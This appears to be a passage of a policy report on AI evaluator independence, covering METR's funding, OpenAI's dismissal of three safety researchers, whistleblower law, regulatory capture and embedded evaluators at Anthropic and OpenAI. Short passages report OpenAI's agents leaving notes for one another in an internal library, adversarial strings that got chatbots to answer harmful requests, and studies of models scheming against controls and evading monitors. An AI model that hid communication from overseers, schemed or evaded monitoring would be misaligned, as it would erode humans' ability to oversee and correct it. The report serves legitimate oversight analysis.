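There is good evidence that a charitable fund linked to a donor holds Anthropic shares. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes reported that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says he does not benefit personally from the shares.

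**It remains unproven that money from that source reaches METR.** The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* states that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Moskovitz backs, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's published list of donors does not name Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which combine money from many donors, so it doesn't rule out an indirect link. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the Anthropic shares did not go to his organisation.

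The claim that METR softens its findings to protect the shares is speculation. Protos did not verify Bass's claims, and neither article identifies a METR finding that changed to suit a donor.

METR's report on OpenAI shows that METR is willing to embarrass a company that gives it access. But the report is poor evidence on Bass's accusation because OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. A fairer test would be to compare METR's conclusions about Anthropic's models with those of evaluators with different funders who examine the same models.

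The evaluators' common background may matter more than any one donor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found many of the same people and funders across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups that includes METR. These people and funders often had links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Epoch AI, whose data on chips and models researchers use widely, has a similar backer in Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

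Shared funders could bias research toward understating or overstating risk. Donors with AI shares would lose money if a report led to a costly ban, while donors who fear catastrophe might prefer to support researchers who find alarming results. If several evaluators rely on the same donors, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

METR tests for conflicts of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR itself and thinks many would. He compares the arrangement to oil investors funding a charity that checks on oil companies. The comparison is a good argument for wider funding and full disclosure, but it doesn't show that any particular report is wrong. Readers can check METR's methods and evidence where it publishes them.

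### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the case began with a leak inquiry. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked secrets about its models' design. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research.

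OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that each did so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told the Journal that staff were not approved to use Signal, but that this was not its only reason for the firings. It has published no evidence or detailed list of violations.

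The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he first removed company secrets and had permission to speak to Greenblatt.

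OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies leaking confidential material to The Information.

The public evidence does not show whose account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, it may have used a leak inquiry to remove outspoken critics, or it may have made a mistake. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said part of him wished it had just been a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people.

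OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the recommendations of the three safety researchers it dismissed, including that it keep outside assessors and an open dialogue with other safety researchers. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would probably have said so whatever its reasons for dismissing them. Its later conduct is better evidence. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, so it has not abandoned outside assessment as the three feared. The agreements do not show how freely its staff will talk to those assessors.

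Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and nobody has measured how common the fear is. But the dismissals could have this effect whatever the company's motive, because employees can see the penalty without knowing exactly what was forbidden. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. Written rules would also help the company protect genuine secrets.

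Trade secrets are also hard to separate from safety information in this dispute. A model's internal design is among a developer's most valuable secrets, but it can determine whether anyone can read the model's reasoning and spot misbehaviour. The Journal reports that Anthropic excludes model designs from what its staff may share with METR.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

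Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who takes a warning to METR rather than to the Attorney General has much weaker protection under SB 53. The law also protects everyday cooperation with an evaluator less clearly than it protects a report about danger. The three OpenAI researchers might not qualify as whistleblowers at all, since they say that they disclosed nothing confidential outside the company and that talking to outsiders was part of their work.

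The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to address a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but that it was still pending in November.

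Developers also have financial power over former staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI could use its exit agreements to make departing employees choose between criticising the company and keeping shares they had already earned, sometimes worth millions of dollars. After the terms became public, OpenAI released most former employees from the restriction on criticism and said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares.

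Employees can be outsiders' only source of early warning. The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026) describes a letter from members of Congress about the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to answer their questions by November 13.

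### Public computing and open-weight models

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, giving researchers access to government computers and to resources donated by companies. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full programme over six years. Taufer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the government had neither fully authorised nor funded it. They also warned that buying chips once is not enough, because equipment becomes obsolete and researchers need training and technical support.

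California's version, CalCompute, was even less developed when SB 53 became law in 2025. The law directs a group of experts to plan a public computing cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.

Neither programme would let academics compete at the frontier. The federal proposal averages about $433 million a year, equal to about four days of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. But that would pay for the computing for more than 1,000 investigations like METR's, or for many experiments on open-weight models. Safety research needs far less computing power than frontier training, so public money could considerably reduce outside researchers' dependence on the companies.

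Sceptics of such spending can point out that outsiders already do good research with open models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open-weight models to find strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's closed models. The American Conservative notes that Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight model, to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work.

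Company support hasn't prevented critical research, as METR's use of OpenAI credits shows. But a developer can withdraw its credits or offer them only for research topics it likes. Public computing removes that risk for much of the work on open models.

Open models are a less reliable guide to a particular closed system. The strings that often defeated OpenAI's models rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude, so outsiders still had to test each product. Experiments on open models also could not have uncovered the messages between OpenAI's agents, because the evidence was in OpenAI's own logs.

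## Regulatory capture and the charge that safety rules protect incumbents

The leading AI developers, on whom outside researchers depend, also help shape the laws that would restrain AI companies. Legislators need the developers' knowledge and would probably write worse rules without it. But critics suspect the developers of wanting safety laws in order to burden smaller rivals that might otherwise catch up. This suspicion is one version of a wider worry about regulatory capture.

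### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company influenced and good laws that companies successfully lobbied for.

The definition of capture doesn't depend on the company's motive. A maker of fire sprinklers may sincerely believe that every hotel should have them, and it will also profit from a law that requires them. The law isn't capture if sprinklers save enough lives to justify their cost, even if the lobbying was cynical, and it may be capture if they don't, even if the company meant well. If Anthropic would profit from a safety law, that is a reason to look harder at the law, but a critic still has to show that the law is bad for the public. That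 is difficult when people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

In economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies support strict rules such as licensing because such rules keep newcomers out. Later researchers widened the term to include companies getting rules weakened or loosely enforced. People on opposite sides of the AI debate can therefore both complain of capture, whether they think a law is too strict or too weak.

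### The channels of influence

Lobbying and campaign money are the most visible channels of industry influence. Sometimes the threat of spending is enough to influence officials. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials interpreted the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

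Companies control much of the information that officials rely on. They can withhold awkward facts, pick flattering examples, or steer discussion towards some problems and away from others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three, and because there are so few developers, officials have few rival experts to consult.

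Staff who move between government and industry take their contacts with them. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would exempt the company from regulatory requirements. An official who hopes for a job in industry might also be lenient with a future employer.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect because they can influence officials without anyone offering them anything. Officials may defer to executives they admire, or come to think that only people who build AI are qualified to judge it. Overlapping funders and friendships among AI evaluators raise a similar concern outside government.

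Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with US policy experts, and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts described agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and information management in 9. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy. A majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the enforcement of any state frontier law, so they are better evidence of how companies seek influence than of whether they succeed.

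Newer research has a similar limit. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can document attempts at influence, but they rarely establish that a law would have been different without those attempts.

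### The incumbent-protection argument

The charge against safety rules runs as follows:

1. The leading developers ask for safety rules.
2. Complying with the rules has a fixed cost, which is much the same for a small company as for a large one.
3. That cost weighs most heavily on new companies and on developers of open-weight models.
4. The rules therefore entrench the leaders.

Howard (2023) made an early case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that newcomers would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one, and that the board granting it would be an obvious target for capture. In October 2026, The American Conservative made the same charge against Anthropic's call for regulation, and compared its supporters to "bootleggers and Baptists". The phrase refers to bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which preachers supported on moral grounds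 and bootleggers supported because they closed legal competitors.

### Whether the leaders ask for rules

Anthropic asks for rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee in 2023 that the government should set up a testing and auditing regime. But much of the political money from other leading companies' executives and investors has gone toward opposing AI regulation.

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants a single, light national approach, while Public First supports stricter oversight. Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit opposes state AI rules and has urged Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm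 Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores, an architect of New York's RAISE Act | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

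Brockman donated personally rather than on behalf of OpenAI, whereas Anthropic gave as a company. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred its gift from being spent on elections, though a restricted gift can still free other money for campaigning.

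The win rates are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores lost his primary even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. Brockman then dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

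Lobbying sums are smaller. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, based on the companies' filings, for a total of $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in its headline comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. By the watchdog's count, the three companies spent 61% more than a year earlier.

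Technology companies also pay for many lobbyists. Fortune (2026) counted 307 working for six of these companies in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. But a lobbying filing lists the subjects a company raised, not the side it took, and as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that the company got the result it wanted.

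The election figures contradict one campaigner's claim to the Project On Government Oversight that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Still, similar spending doesn't give the two sides equal influence. A federal law must pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents can block a bill by persuading far fewer people.

The premise that leading companies ask for strict rules therefore fits Anthropic much better than the industry as a whole. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. A former congressional staffer suggested a more modest motive to Wei and colleagues, which is that some companies may support regulation because they want the law to require what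 they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to match them.

### What compliance costs a small developer

Few good figures exist for the cost of AI rules. A post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply.

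Suppose a law imposes a fixed cost of $6 million a year on every covered developer for lawyers, security staff and testing.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if it covers only revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 12% of revenue | Nothing |
| $600 million | 1% of revenue | 1% of revenue |
| $20 billion | 0.03% of revenue | 0.03% of revenue |

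If the law covers everyone, the small developer pays a share of its revenue 400 times as large as the large developer's. That cost, 12% of its revenue, could wipe out its profit. The revenue threshold exempts the small developer, but the medium-sized one still pays about 33 times the large one's share. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue also has to pay $6 million to comply, three times the revenue it gained. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp lines. Lawmakers could soften the jump in costs by phasing duties in.

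The fixed cost also looks small beside the other costs of competing at the frontier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, so the hypothetical $6 million would add 6%. It would add about 0.01% to the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought that concerns about regulatory barriers didn't apply to billion-dollar training runs. That argument is strong for rich newcomers but weak for universities and small companies that adapt existing models, which a badly drafted law could also cover.

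The main problem for open-weight developers may be rules they can't comply with, however much money they have. They can't monitor or recall a model once other people have copies, so a law that required either would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model it covered. They could still comply with a duty to publish a safety framework.

### When a burden becomes a barrier

How much a safety rule entrenches the leading companies depends mostly on what it requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes process rules, such as registering a large model with the government, from substantive limits on how companies may deploy models. It argues that process rules often have little downside, while substantive limits require carefully weighing benefits and drawbacks.

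Howard's argument applies most strongly to licensing. A spending or revenue threshold can exempt small companies that stay behind the frontier, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would eventually need a licence. Delay would also hurt that newcomer more than the leaders. If approval took six months, a company with one model would have nothing to sell in that time, while an established company could keep selling its previous model. The licensing board would also have a reason to be cautious, because the public would blame it for approving a dangerous model but might never hear about a useful one it rejected.

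Defenders of licensing can accept all this and still think licensing is worthwhile if the danger is great enough. Aviation rules make it harder to start an airline, but few passengers would want to abolish them. Howard replies that concentrating control over powerful AI is itself a grave danger, so a licence that reduced the risk of accidents could increase the risk of domination. The two sides disagree about how large each risk is, and the companies' motives can't settle that.

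A self-interested warning can also be true. If Amodei would call AI dangerous whether or not it was, his warnings aren't evidence either way. The sensible response is to look for evidence he doesn't control, such as Hugging Face's own records of the July attack. The same caution applies to his opponents. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI start-ups. Its objections to regulation are therefore no more disinterested than his warnings.

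### Looking for capture in California's law

Signs that help distinguish capture from sound regulation include who bears the heaviest duties, what changed while the bill was passing, whether penalties are large enough to matter to the companies, and whether officials can tighten the rules later. California's SB 53 does well on the first and rather badly on the rest.

The law's $500 million revenue threshold keeps its heaviest duties off small companies. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That count is rough, because Brookings also claims in the same article that no current model meets the law's compute threshold, which would leave nobody covered. Frontier developers with less revenue still have to publish a short report with each new model, but that is a weak barrier for anyone who can afford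 to train one.

The changes made before the law passed look more like a weakening of the rules than protection for incumbents against competitors. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers. The higher threshold spared smaller companies, while dropping the audits mainly relieved the largest ones. A bill's opponents can include trade groups and others besides developers, so the analysis doesn't prove that any particular company got what it wanted. One reasonable objection to the audits was that few people in 2025 were qualified to do them, though the bill would have allowed about four years to train more.

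Penalties are low for companies of this size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* reports that Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $1 million roughly every eight minutes. New York's regulators can also write new rules, whereas California's can only recommend that the legislature update the law's definitions.

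Critics of Anthropic can also point out that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress in 2026 with Public First's help. The help came after the law had passed, so it can't explain the law's contents, but it might encourage other legislators to write laws that Anthropic likes.

On this evidence, SB 53 does little to protect the leading companies from new competitors. There is a better case that its opponents made it too lenient on the companies it regulates, which is the kind of capture most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared. California's legislators could test this by trying to restore the mandatory audits that were dropped from the bill. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised in the White House Accord to use external auditors, so the attempt would show which of them are willing to have that promise enforced.

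## Evaluators placed inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that promised external auditors in the White House Accord, agreed in autumn 2026 to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly as much access as an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access lets evaluators observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses it, and speak directly to staff.

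Most outside testers have had a narrower job than embedded evaluators. A contractor receives a finished model and a question, such as whether the model can help a hacker, and reports the answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such work as a way to confirm claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. An auditor compares what a company did with a standard written in advance. A regulator has legal powers and can punish a refusal. An embedded evaluator sees much more than a contractor but has no legal powers and, as Anthropic admits, no agreed standard for what to see or how to report it.

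In May 2026, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another in an internal software library. An embedded evaluator reading the logs might have noticed, although OpenAI's own staff missed the significance of what they saw. A contractor testing a commercial product that month would not have seen the notes. An auditor would have asked only if the standard required the company to review that kind of log. A regulator could have ordered the tests to stop, but only after someone told it about the notes.

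### Anthropic's three tiers

Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators on September 12, in the essay that called for slower development. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access:

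- **Tier one.** Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Tier two.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
- **Tier three.** Evaluators have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in tier two.

METR is the only organisation in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural secrets could leak because the evaluators may also work with other developers, but it will generally try to share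 such details with the evaluators, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. Anthropic says, however, that it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after this review.

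The consulting company Accenture has a different arrangement, because Anthropic pays it. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice UK AISI's budget, though the money is for "building capacity", which could cover much besides checking Anthropic's models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also sells help with deploying AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

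### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors with separate tasks.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what they will investigate: whether training rewards a model for undermining the controls on it, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

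METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also intend to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff will have access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

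Goodfire, which develops tools for reading models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire could still find and help fix serious faults, but this role provides less oversight than the other three.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the OpenAI terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have described in most detail.

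| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the organisations and must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Payment | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing |
| Staff and time | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Systems | Roughly those open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and tools for each task |
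| People | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged material and normally model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical reasons or trade secrets |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, though in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
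| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms for METR are better than OpenAI's in almost every respect. But METR is a single organisation, whereas OpenAI has admitted several with different methods, so one team may catch another's mistake. Because METR is present at both companies, it can also compare them, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

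### Talking to employees

Employees know which alarms their colleagues ignore and which tests they skip to meet deadlines. At OpenAI, an Apollo researcher can talk to staff on an approved list. If anyone else makes contact, the researcher must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

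Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list wants to tell Apollo that monitoring failed for a week during training. OpenAI would learn that the engineer has something to say before Apollo hears it. If Apollo hears the account, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

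Attestation is a reasonable safeguard, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published rumour could do real damage. But it also lets the company decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. The approved list is harder to defend, especially six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contacts with outsiders. An engineer who remembers those dismissals might say nothing, and nobody would know that Apollo had missed a warning.

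Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's messages on Slack, the office chat system. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. It also says that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

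### The terms METR proposed

METR published a proposed standard on October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its programme. In it, METR asked developers to give evaluators employee-like access to code and infrastructure, to allow private interviews with staff and the prompt publication of assessments, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

METR has an interest in this standard because stricter terms would give it more access and influence. It was also presumably finishing its own agreement with Anthropic at the time, which would help explain why the agreement and the standard fit so well. Its requests are still reasonable, because an evaluator who cannot describe the limits of an investigation may leave readers with false confidence.

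Anthropic comes close on access, but excluding model architecture leaves a gap because the design can matter to safety. Anthropic's encouragement to share information is also weaker than a guarantee that interviews will stay private. METR can publish without approval, but how quickly it will do so under the new terms is untested.

OpenAI does well on openness about limits, since Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo's terms fall well short on private interviews. On access, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment at OpenAI was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

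### How much a redaction can hide

Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Its 2026 agreements with METR show how much these terms can vary.

Under the oldest terms, Anthropic could block publication entirely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company had this right but made no redactions. The reviewers had no internal access beyond the private version of the risk report.

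A separate METR team had much more access but considerably more trouble publishing. Its members, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

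Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

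Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would have helped other developers go faster, increasing the danger that worried METR. He may well be right, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without reading the redacted passages.

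The assessment began before the embedded programme, and McCandlish describes them as separate. Under the new agreement, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as examples. Some of what Anthropic removed in November might not fit any of those. METR's first report under the new terms will show whether Anthropic has given up the power to redact evidence only because it would be useful to competitors.

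The public learned something new from the November work, even though it was heavily redacted. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97. The public version wasn't exactly false, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it might be to a factor of two, which a contractor testing a finished model could not have discovered.

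### Six people in a large company

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports, because employee-level access gives it as much to read as an employee has. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his view. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents to do their analysis, and Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as saying that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

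The objection is strongest if people expect the six evaluators to certify that Anthropic is safe. They can do useful work without reading everything, for instance by choosing one claim in a risk report and tracing it back to the raw data. A second team could repeat a sample of their checks to estimate how much the six miss. Krell suggests adding evaluators as models become more capable.

Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke, and warns that calling METR a check may discourage efforts to create a real one. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make it easier to verify whether the company is meeting its responsibility for safety, but do not reduce that responsibility. The two positions are compatible. METR can give Congress or a court better evidence than either would otherwise have, but leaving the decision to METR would be a mistake.

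Mowshowitz is more favourable to OpenAI than most critics of its programme. He thinks the company chose credible assessors and valuable questions without being forced to, but that the result does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's announcement refers to the White House Accord but does not mention the September promise, and he takes this omission as a sign that the company may be retreating to an easier commitment.

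### What the White House Accord asks

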